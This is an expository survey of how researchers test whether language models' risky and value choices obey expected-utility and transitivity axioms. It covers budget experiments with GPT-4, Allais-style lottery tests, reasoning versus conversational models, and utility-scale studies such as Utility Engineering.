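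μₛ *u*′(*x*ₜ(*s*)) = λₜ *p*ₜ(*s*),

where μₛ is the probability that the chooser assigns to state *s*, *u*′ is the extra utility from one more unit of money, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of budget in round *t*. Each price therefore equals μₛ *u*′(*x*ₜ(*s*)) / λₜ. When one multiplies the price ratios, every μ and every λ appears as often above the line as below it, so they cancel. Only the ratios of *u*′ remain. If *u* is concave, *u*′ is never higher at the larger payoff than at the smaller one, so the product can't exceed 1.

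This shows that expected utility with a concave utility function implies SARSEU. Echenique and Saito also prove the converse, so a chooser who passes could have maximised expected utility in every round. But the chooser's beliefs may be far from the true odds. The chooser who always spends 80% on the second security passes even if a fair coin decides the state. When the odds are known, the test should be made stricter by dividing each price by the probability of its state and dropping the condition that states balance. The purchase of (20, 40) at the prices (1, 2) then fails by itself.

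Echenique and Saito give an example that passes GARP and fails SARSEU. A chooser buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). The chooser could have afforded (2, 2) when buying (8, 0), but could not have afforded (8, 0) when buying (2, 2), so there is no cycle. The SARSEU violation comes from comparing two pairs of quantities. For state 1, the 8 is paired with the 2 from the other round, and for state 2, the 2 is paired with the 0. Each state and each round appears once among the larger quantities and once among the smaller, so SARSEU requires the product of the price ratios to be at most 1. The ratios are 1/1 and 2/1, and their product is 2.

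Andrews turns the axiom into a continuous score, *E*. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a pair counts only if *e* times the left payoff is still larger than the right one. *E* is the largest *e* at which the choices pass. In the example, the pair of 8 and 2 stops counting once *e* falls to 0.25, so *E* is 0.25 although the CCEI is 1. *E* compares payoffs, while the CCEI compares costs, so *E* is not a share of the budget. Andrews proves that *E* equals 1 exactly when SARSEU holds, so it avoids the CCEI's problem with ties. At fixed prices, *E* also changes without jumps as the choices change, if all payoffs are positive.

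### Defensible choices that fail

A chooser can fail SARSEU for reasons many people would accept, such as liking risk over some range of payoffs. Echenique and Saito (2015) point out in a supplement that the concavity of utility matters in their theorem, although it makes no difference in Afriat's. In their example, the two states are equally likely, and each unit of money adds 5 to utility up to 2 units, 0.1 from there to 6 units, and 6 after that. The chooser might need 2 units for rent and have no other use for money until there is enough for a car. This chooser would buy (2, 2) on one occasion and (8, 0) on another, maximising expected utility each time.

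SARSEU also rules out state-dependent utility, where money is worth more in some states than in others. Suppose a homeowner's house floods in state 2. At prices (1, 2), the homeowner buys $400 for the dry state and $500 for the flood. Later, with more to spend and prices at (2, 1), the homeowner buys $1,000 for the dry state and $900 for the flood. Both times the larger payoff is in the state where money costs twice as much, so the product of the price ratios is 4. No single belief about floods explains this if a dollar is worth the same in both states. But the first $500 might pay for somewhere to stay, and further money might matter less in a flood than in an ordinary year. The homeowner's choices satisfy a weaker axiom from Echenique and Saito, which allows such preferences by requiring each pair to compare payoffs for the same state.

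Ambiguity aversion is harder to detect. Echenique and Saito prove that, with two states and two rounds, choices fit the worst-case rule exactly when they fit subjective expected utility. Even the three-state example above passes SARSEU, because beliefs of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 would explain both purchases. The participants' knowledge that state 2 has a probability of 1/3 rules those beliefs out. To detect ambiguity aversion with so few choices, an experimenter must state at least one probability and include it in the test.

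Andrews suggests that some people might want an AI system to be averse to unknown odds, so a low *E* is not necessarily a defect. The four scores that Dembo and colleagues use would help identify the cause of a low *E*.

### GPT-4's portfolios

On 5 August 2026, Andrews wrote that there appeared to be no revealed preference tests of subjective expected utility on language-model data. Such a test would offer a model securities that pay out on events such as rain in a named city, and would vary their prices.

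There is better evidence for choices with known odds. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo much the same two-asset task as in the 2023 experiment. In the decision version, they told the model to act as a human decision maker and asked for 25 choices one at a time, leaving its earlier answers in the prompt. In the recommendation version, they told it to advise a customer, and it gave all 25 recommendations in one response. A third version also showed the model 25 earlier choices by one of 1,182 Dutch adults who had taken part in an experiment that Syngjoo Choi and three co-authors published in 2014.

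Kim and colleagues measured the distance from expected utility with an index that Echenique, Imai and Saito developed. The calculation assumes that the chooser can misjudge the relative odds of the states by a different amount in each round. The index is the smallest number *e* for which misjudgements by a factor of at most 1 + *e* would make every choice fit expected utility with a concave utility function. An index of 0 means a perfect fit. Buying (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) gives an index of 1, because the chooser would have to think the second state at least twice as likely as the first.

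| Chooser | Runs or people | Mean CCEI | Mean deviation from expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, deciding | 300 | 0.998 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4, recommending | 100 | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4, recommending after seeing a person's choices | 1,182 | 0.970 | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, deciding | 300 | 1.000 | 0.185 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, recommending | 100 | 0.989 | 0.506 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, recommending after seeing a person's choices | 1,182 | 0.902 | 1.998 |
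| People | 1,182 | 0.881 | 3.006 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's own choices are remarkably consistent with expected utility. The index averaged 0.106, which is hard to achieve because the worst round determines each run's index. In 95% of the decision runs, the index was at most 0.184, so GPT-4 never chose a dominated portfolio in those runs when one asset's return was more than 18.4% above the other's.

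The fit was close but not exact. At least half of the decision runs had a CCEI of 0.997 or less, so they violated GARP and could not have come from any utility function. The index was also above zero in at least 95% of them. Part of the deviation looks systematic. When Kim and colleagues fitted a utility function that can weight the two payoffs unequally, the average estimated weights for GPT-4 were about 0.53 on the better payoff and 0.47 on the worse one, whereas expected utility requires 0.50 on each. A difference of that size could produce an index of up to 0.12, which is close to what they measured. But the estimate depends on the family of utility functions they assumed.

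The gap between GPT-4 and people is harder to interpret, because the index can be large when very little money is at stake. Suppose the returns are $0.90 and $0.40, and a chooser who wants the same payoff in both states rounds the allocation to 30 and 70 points. The payoffs are then $27 and $28, with the extra dollar in the more expensive state. The index is at least 1.25, although swapping the two payoffs would save only 1.4% of the budget. Echenique and colleagues describe a participant who bought nearly equal amounts every time and had a large index but a perfect CCEI-type score for expected utility. They also warn against comparing the index across different sets of budgets. Kim and colleagues used the same 25 pairs of returns in every run, whereas the Dutch participants each faced their own budgets.

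All 300 runs also used those 25 pairs, so they measure how much GPT-4's answers vary at one set of prices, not how it would do at 300 different sets. In both versions, the model could have copied its earlier answers.

A model could score a perfect 0 on the deviation index without considering risk, for example by splitting the points evenly in every round or by dividing them in proportion to the returns, as GPT-3.5-Turbo roughly did in 2023. The first rule maximises expected utility for someone with logarithmic utility, and the second does so for someone with square-root utility. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the fit would hold if the wording changed.

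The recommendations based on other people's choices were less consistent, in some cases because the person's own choices were inconsistent. One Dutch participant had bought dominated portfolios in 8 of 25 rounds, and GPT-4 recommended dominated portfolios to this person 4 times. In one case, it put 78 points on an asset that returned $0.42 per point and 22 on an asset that returned $0.70, for payoffs of about $33 and $15. Swapping the two payoffs between the assets would have taken 84 points instead of 100. A financial adviser would probably have pointed out the client's mistake instead of repeating it.

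Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 simulated customers who never contradicted themselves and whose tastes the researchers knew. After seeing one past choice, the model gave cautious and bold customers much the same advice. With perfect advice, a difference of 1 in the customers' risk aversion would go with a difference of 1 in the risk aversion implied by the advice. The actual difference was about 0.33 after 10 choices and about 0.47 after 175. GPT-4 hardly picked up how much weight the customers gave to the worse payoff, however many choices it saw. Yet the average CCEI of its recommendations was 1.000 throughout, so the advice could be perfectly consistent without suiting the customer.

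## Do models obey the expected-utility axioms when choosing between lotteries?

Most experiments on how language models handle risk ask the model to choose between two lotteries rather than divide a budget. A single choice reveals much less than dividing a budget does, but the experimenter can pick the lotteries so that a particular combination of choices would break a particular axiom.

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known combination in 1953. One question offers a choice between A and B, and another between C and D.

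| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

People typically choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance feels much the same as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. If A has a higher expected utility than B, subtracting 0.89*u*($1 million) from both sides leaves

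0.11*u*($1 million) > 0.10*u*($5 million) + 0.01*u*($0).

If D has a higher expected utility than C, subtracting 0.89*u*($0) from both sides leaves the same inequality the other way round.

The choices break the independence axiom. Each lottery can be described as a draw from 100 tickets. On 11 of them, A and C pay $1 million, while B and D pay $5 million on ten of those tickets and nothing on the eleventh. The other 89 tickets pay $1 million under A and B, and nothing under C and D. The choice between A and B therefore differs from the choice between C and D only in what those 89 tickets pay. Since they pay the same under both options in each pair, under the axiom they shouldn't affect which option is chosen.

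Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, describes a different diagnosis by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who allowed a chooser's utilities to be indeterminate. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, expected utility favours A and C when the utility of $1 million is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and B and D when it is below. Someone who hasn't settled whether that utility is 0.85 or 0.95 has no preference in either question. They can take the certain million in one and the chance at the larger prize in the other without violating independence. Their preferences violate completeness instead, and the answers alone can't show which axiom was violated.

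*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that independence can also hold if the outcomes include what might have happened. Ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be worse than ending up with nothing when that was likely anyway. Getting nothing in B (a 1% chance) and getting nothing in D (a 90% chance) would then be different outcomes, so the two questions would no longer have the same structure.

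### Noise can look like a violation

Experimenters often use the common ratio test, which is closely related to the Allais questions. It keeps the choice between C and D, but the other question offers either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Multiplying both chances by 0.11 gives C and D, so expected utility requires the same preference in both questions.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, cite a survey in which 78% of 143 studies of people found evidence of the usual reversal. But random errors could explain some of this evidence. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. Multiplying the chances by 0.11 also multiplies the difference in expected utility by 0.11, so mistakes become more common. Under a standard logistic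 formula for errors, a person who takes the certain million 90% of the time would choose C over D only 56% of the time. About 40% of this person's pairs of answers would show the usual reversal, combining the certain million with D, and about 6% would show the opposite one.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter criterion. An expected-utility maximiser who picks the certain million more than half the time should also pick C more than half the time, as the person in this example does. By that criterion, 41% of the 143 studies show the usual reversal and 7% show the opposite one. In a newer dataset with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, each occurs 10% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the lotteries.

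This criterion suits language models because an experimenter can ask the same question hundreds of times in new sessions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that a model's choice is a probability distribution over the options, so variation in its answers isn't irrational in itself.

### One test for each axiom

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms separately on several families of models, including Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. They set the sampling temperature to 0 and scored each axiom by the share of cases that satisfied it.

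- Completeness: in the order-reversal test described earlier, one question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. An answer such as "incomparable" also counted as a violation.
- Transitivity: the model compared every pair in a set of three options. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting the person die, and telling the truth and letting the person die.
- Continuity: the model chose between $20 for certain and a lottery that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. As *p* rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, the model was supposed to switch only once.
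- Independence: the model's preference between two lotteries had to stay the same after the researchers mixed both with a third. In one example, it chose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

Models that wrote out their reasoning obeyed the axioms more often than those that didn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues considered the other models too inconsistent to have measurable preferences and estimated utilities only for the reasoning models.

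The tests differ greatly in difficulty. Anyone who wants more money will pass the independence example, including someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's questions. The instruction to maximise monetary gain makes that example even easier. A model that computes expected payoffs would also pass the Allais test, because B and D have the higher expected payoffs.

A model that always picks the first option can also pass the transitivity test. In the published example, the lie is listed first in both questions that include it, and silence is listed before the truth. The model would seem to rank the lie above silence and silence above the truth, which is transitive. The completeness test is largely a test for position bias, since it would catch this model.

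Tak and colleagues also tested reasoning models without giving them an objective. Qwen3-4B switched from the certain amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payoff became higher, and its estimated utility for money was close to linear. Always choosing the option with the higher expected payoff satisfies all four axioms, so written reasoning may improve the scores simply by leading the model to calculate expected payoffs.

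When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs. Extreme caution is compatible with expected utility, but emotional prompts also modestly lowered scores for obeying the axioms, and stronger prompts lowered them further. The prompts therefore made choices less consistent as well as changing attitudes to risk.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found an even clearer division between models that reason first and models that answer directly. They tested 20 models: seven widely used ones such as GPT-5.1, seven smaller open models, and six snapshots from the training of Olmo 3. They also questioned 360 people in the United States. Each model and person faced three pairs of lotteries, once as gains and once as losses. The table shows the gains, with the higher value in each comparison in bold.

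| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs | Expected utilities if *u*(*x*) = √*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | **33** and 32.64 | 3.30 and **3.33** |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | **4,000** and 3,500 | 56.6 and **59.2** |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and **0.80** | 0.26 and **0.40** |

Ge and colleagues asked the models each version of a question ten times at temperature 1, and compared the answers with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this benchmark was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they call conversational models. For people it was only 0.14, but their answers didn't closely match those of the conversational models either. The closest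 model was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers had a correlation of 0.42 with people's.

Maximising expected payoff is much stricter than maximising expected utility, because it allows only a straight-line utility function. As the last column shows, someone with square-root utility would give a different answer from the benchmark's in two of the three pairs without violating any axiom. GPT-3.5-Turbo's budget choices in 2023 roughly fitted square-root utility, so a model can do well in a budget experiment and still score badly on this benchmark.

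Any set of answers to these three questions about gains is consistent with expected utility, because each pair has its own prizes and some increasing utility function fits any combination of choices. A high correlation with the benchmark shows that a model's choices are close to one particular kind of expected utility, but a model with a low correlation may still be rational.

The better evidence against the conversational models is that their choices depended strongly on two things that shouldn't matter: which lottery came first and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. A utility function can't account for this unless the model was indifferent between the lotteries. Order had almost no effect on the three reasoning models.

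The results for gains and losses are harder to interpret because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so the two versions are different problems rather than one problem reworded. Ge and colleagues gave the highest consistency score to choosers who reversed their choice, for example by taking the 80% chance of winning 5,000 and the certain loss of 3,500. Reversing is correct for someone maximising expected payoff. But a cautious expected-utility maximiser who took the certain amount both times would score 0 on that pair. Someone who took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, as people often do, would get a perfect score. This may help explain why people appeared less sensitive to the change than conversational models did.

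Three pairs are also too few to estimate tastes. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a model of how people actually make risky choices, and both fitted the answers about equally well. Yet one version suggested that the human group was extremely averse to risk, with an exponent of 0.04 on money, while the other suggested that it was almost neutral, with an exponent of 0.87.

### Described odds and experienced odds

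In another condition, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each lottery. All seven widely used models moved away from the payoff-maximising benchmark and towards the human answers. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, moved closer to the benchmark.

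A list of sampled payoffs gives only an estimate of the odds. In the pair with prizes of 100 and 96, a model that correctly averaged 20 payoffs from each lottery would pick the one with the lower true expected payoff almost half the time. Many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20. But sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the conversational models' shift, since GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little when they saw histories drawn in the same way.

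### Does mathematical training make the difference?

Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared related open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and found that the versions trained for mathematics or reasoning behaved much more like payoff maximisers when the prompt stated the odds. The open reasoning models, especially the smaller ones, also deviated far from the benchmark when the prompt gave histories of payoffs instead.

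These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training from that of the written reasoning it encourages. The history of Olmo 3 suggests that the training isn't enough. Its developers started the 7-billion-parameter conversational version from a checkpoint that had already learned to reason in writing. When the prompt stated the odds, that checkpoint chose almost exactly as the benchmark did, but the conversational version no longer did so after further training. Tak and colleagues' comparison of models with and without written reasoning also suggests that the reasoning itself matters.

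Asking a conversational model to explain its choice is not a reliable substitute. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often undid some of the gain. Both prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could answer first and justify its answer afterwards. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether the order mattered.

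### Are more advanced models more human?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 six questions about preferences, 100 times each. Newer models and larger models gave fewer answers that the researchers classed as rational. Newer models also gave more human-like answers. Larger models did too, but that increase could have been due to chance.

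One test uses a pair of questions from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In the first, the model is told to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it is told to imagine receiving $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having even chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the certain amount when the question describes gains and gamble when it describes losses.

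The table shows how the four largest recent models answered this question and the four other questions about risk. The first number is the percentage of rational answers and the second is the percentage of human-like answers. The rest were neither.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amounts as gains or losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
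| Weighing losses more than gains | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Distorting probabilities | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging gambles separately, not together | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, and all had to give their choice before their explanation. They are therefore best compared with Ge and colleagues' conversational models, which were also inconsistent and behaved somewhat more like people than the reasoning models did. Among Ge and colleagues' open models, larger ones tended to resemble people more, although they also came closer to maximising expected payoff.

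The studies also define rationality differently. Bini and colleagues count only the certain amount as rational in both versions of Kahneman and Tversky's question. Ge and colleagues count it as a mistake to choose a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000. A chooser with square-root utility for final wealth and little other money would take the certain amount each time, so it would get full marks in the first study and lose marks in the second.

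In Kahneman and Tversky's question, the two options also have the same expected payoff. A payoff maximiser could choose either one each time, so the human pattern is consistent with maximising expected payoff. The question would be a better test if the certain gain were $450 instead of $500 and the certain loss were $550 instead of $500, because a payoff maximiser would then have to gamble both times.

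Newer models do seem to behave differently when the options tie on expected payoff. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models choices between even-chance gambles and certain amounts, with stakes of up to £12. Five of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-nano) gambled at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. When the two were equal, most models preferred the certain amount. Such a model may look like a payoff maximiser in an experiment with few ties and a cautious chooser in one with many.

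Some models were less orderly. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected payoff, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled at all. But the models showed little sign of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. People are estimated to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, whereas estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times.

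Both types of model prefer known odds to unknown ones. All four models in the table always showed this human preference, and Tak and colleagues found it to be strong in reasoning models too. Their question compared a known 50% chance with an unknown one. Choosing the known chance once doesn't violate expected utility, because the choice could come from a pessimistic guess about the unknown odds.

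Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only 4.3 percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. On three of the questions, adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Giving a model the theory therefore helped less than written reasoning seems to in the other experiments.

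The comparison is indirect because both the models and the questions differed. A model may also have learned the usual answers to Kahneman and Tversky's famous questions, whereas Ge and colleagues changed the classic numbers to reduce that risk. Giving one model the same unfamiliar questions with and without written reasoning would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

### Cycles among gambles

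Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, looked for cycles in the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Three of their five sets of gambles came from a 1969 experiment by Tversky. One of these sets ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A person may ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the higher prize, but pick the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles, which produces a cycle.

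Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, such as fractions or percentages, for 60,000 choices in total. The models had to answer with a single piece of text, so they couldn't reason first. Because the answers varied between runs, the researchers tested two versions of transitivity that allow for randomness. In both, *P*(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B.

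- Weak stochastic transitivity: if *P*(AB) and *P*(BC) are both at least ½, *P*(AC) must be at least ½ too. The majority choices then form a ranking.
- The mixture model: each answer comes from some complete ranking, but the ranking may change at random from one answer to the next. This requires *P*(AB) + *P*(BC) − *P*(AC) ≤ 1 for any three gambles.

Neither condition implies the other. A model that switches evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB satisfies the mixture model, but its majority choices are intransitive because it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. A model that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time has transitive majority choices, but no mixture of rankings can produce those percentages.

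Song and colleagues used a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, to compare each condition with an unrestricted alternative. Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these concerned the mixture model, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. All 11 involved versions trained for chat or instructions rather than base models, which are trained only to predict text.

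This is weak evidence that the base models had stable preferences. The researchers pooled the results from the two orders before running the tests, so a model that always picked the first gamble would seem to choose each gamble half the time. Such a model would satisfy both conditions, and so would one that chose at random. Separate results for each order would show whether the models were responding to the gambles at all.

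Other work suggests that the problem is real. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored perfectly on transitivity but only 0.27 on treating two identical portfolios alike. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter version of transitivity and found larger inconsistencies than random variation around one set of utilities could explain.

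### How closely do choices follow expected utility?

Helzner proposes a continuous measure instead of a pass or a fail. It assumes that a model chooses option *r* with probability

exp(α EU(*r*)) / Σ exp(α EU(*s*)),

where the sum covers all the options on offer. The number α is the model's sensitivity to subjective expected utility, meaning expected utility calculated with the chooser's own beliefs about the odds. At α = 0 the model picks at random, and as α grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and one of two options is better by 0.1. The model picks the better option 73% of the time if α is 10 and more than 99% of the time if α is 50.

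In simulations, Helzner could recover α well from a realistic number of choices, but not the beliefs and utilities behind those choices. Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce nearly the same expected utilities, and α depends only on the expected utilities. Adding choices with known odds barely improved the estimates of utility.

Helzner then tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different sampling temperatures. The tasks involved insurance claims and draws from urns with partly unknown contents. The method detected a difference in sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner presents these results as a demonstration and warns against using them to rank the two models.

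The method assumes expected utility and treats departures from it as noise. If a model dislikes unknown odds, as the models in the other experiments did, its systematic caution with the urns could distort the estimate of α. The formula also produces the kind of random error that Echenique and Tserenjigmid warn about, so a model that follows it can show the usual reversal even though its underlying utilities never change. To test whether a model violates independence, an experimenter therefore still needs to ask both questions many times and compare the majority choices.

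## How do results from larger menus differ from two-option tests?

Models look more consistent in two-option tests than when the menu changes size. When a model chooses between the options in a set two at a time, its majority choices usually come close to forming a ranking. But adding a third option, even one the model should never pick, often changes the odds that it picks one of the first two over the other. Two-option tests can't detect this change because they never add a third option.

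### One scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a large two-option test. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which to ask about, favouring pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes that had appeared less often.

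The researchers fitted a single scale to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*), and its utility varies around that average with a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*xy*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, one ranking with some random variation accounts for most of them.

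The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Cycles among three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

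The scale was also robust to changes in presentation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave strongly correlated utilities when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, added typing errors, or put the question after a long programming task.

The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues derived from the scale. For each type of good, they fitted utility as *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity, then calculated which quantities of two goods had equal utility. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends on the fitted curves having the right shape as well as on the model's answers.

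The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so position bias would look like indifference, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with gambles. Part of the increase in decisiveness with model size could therefore come from weaker position bias.

### Does a better version of an option still win?

A utility scale can fit a fixed set of answers well and still fail on new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by writing three better and three worse variants of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For the outcome that a person is happy for ten minutes, the variants ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. They then compared the original and its six variants with each of 30 fixed alternatives, asking every question 20 times, ten in each order.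 A better version should win at least as often as a worse one.

*Incoherent Values?* reports in its summary that models picked the better of two versions of an outcome 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each version with a fixed alternative, the rate at which they chose it rose or held steady with every improvement in only 59.5% of comparisons. For example, GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, became less likely to choose a person's happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the person's previous peak to a new one.

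Written reasoning raised the share of comparisons without a fall from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4, from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4-Nano. Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale, although it comes mainly from one family of models.

The measure counts a fall from 50% to 45% as a failure, although the difference is only one answer in 20 and could be chance. But a model that always picks the first option passes, because it has a winning rate of exactly 50% for every version. This may have helped some of the weaker models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

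### One scale or several?

Falls of this kind don't have to produce cycles. If an improved option wins 80% of the time where the original won 90%, the majority choice is the same. What they do violate is strong stochastic transitivity. Write *P*(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B. If *P*(AB) and *P*(BC) are both at least ½, this condition requires

*P*(AC) ≥ the larger of *P*(AB) and *P*(BC).

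The weak version in the previous section only required *P*(AC) to be at least ½. The reasoning behind the strong version is that A ranks further above C than above B, so it should be chosen over C at least as often as over B.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young use this condition to challenge the single scale in *Utility Engineering*. They gave seven open models all 1,225 pairs from each of four sets of 50 items. Two sets had questions with right answers, which were which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders, with four versions of the instructions and randomly chosen letters as labels.

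Some violations are inevitable in a finite sample, so the researchers worked out how many to expect from a single scale:

1. Calculate how often each item wins on average against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the winner of a pair from the gap between the two averages. The curve must rise with the gap but can otherwise take any shape.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with as many comparisons as the model made.
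4. Compare the average shortfall in *P*(AC) in the real answers with the shortfall in the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. The difference remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither wording nor order can explain it. The excess was largest for Olmo 3 7B on the runaway car, at 9.2 percentage points, and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

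Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain such answers, however noisy. Their test supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. The formula in *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have its own variance, and choices based on such a scale can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. B then beats C 99% of the time and A beats B 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third. The cycle in gpt-oss-20b's answers is harder to explain, because independent normal noise around one scale can produce a cycle in the majority choices only through sampling error.

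The proposed explanation is a mixture of rankings, as in the previous section. If a model uses the ranking ABC 60% of the time and CAB 40% of the time, it always picks A over B, but picks B over C and A over C only 60% of the time. That breaks strong stochastic transitivity although each answer comes from a perfectly consistent ranking. In the researchers' formula, the model uses ranking *k* with probability πₖ, and the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is

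*P*(*ij*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

Here θᵢₖ is item *i*'s score in ranking *k*, and αₖ is the probability that the model chooses at random instead of using the scores.

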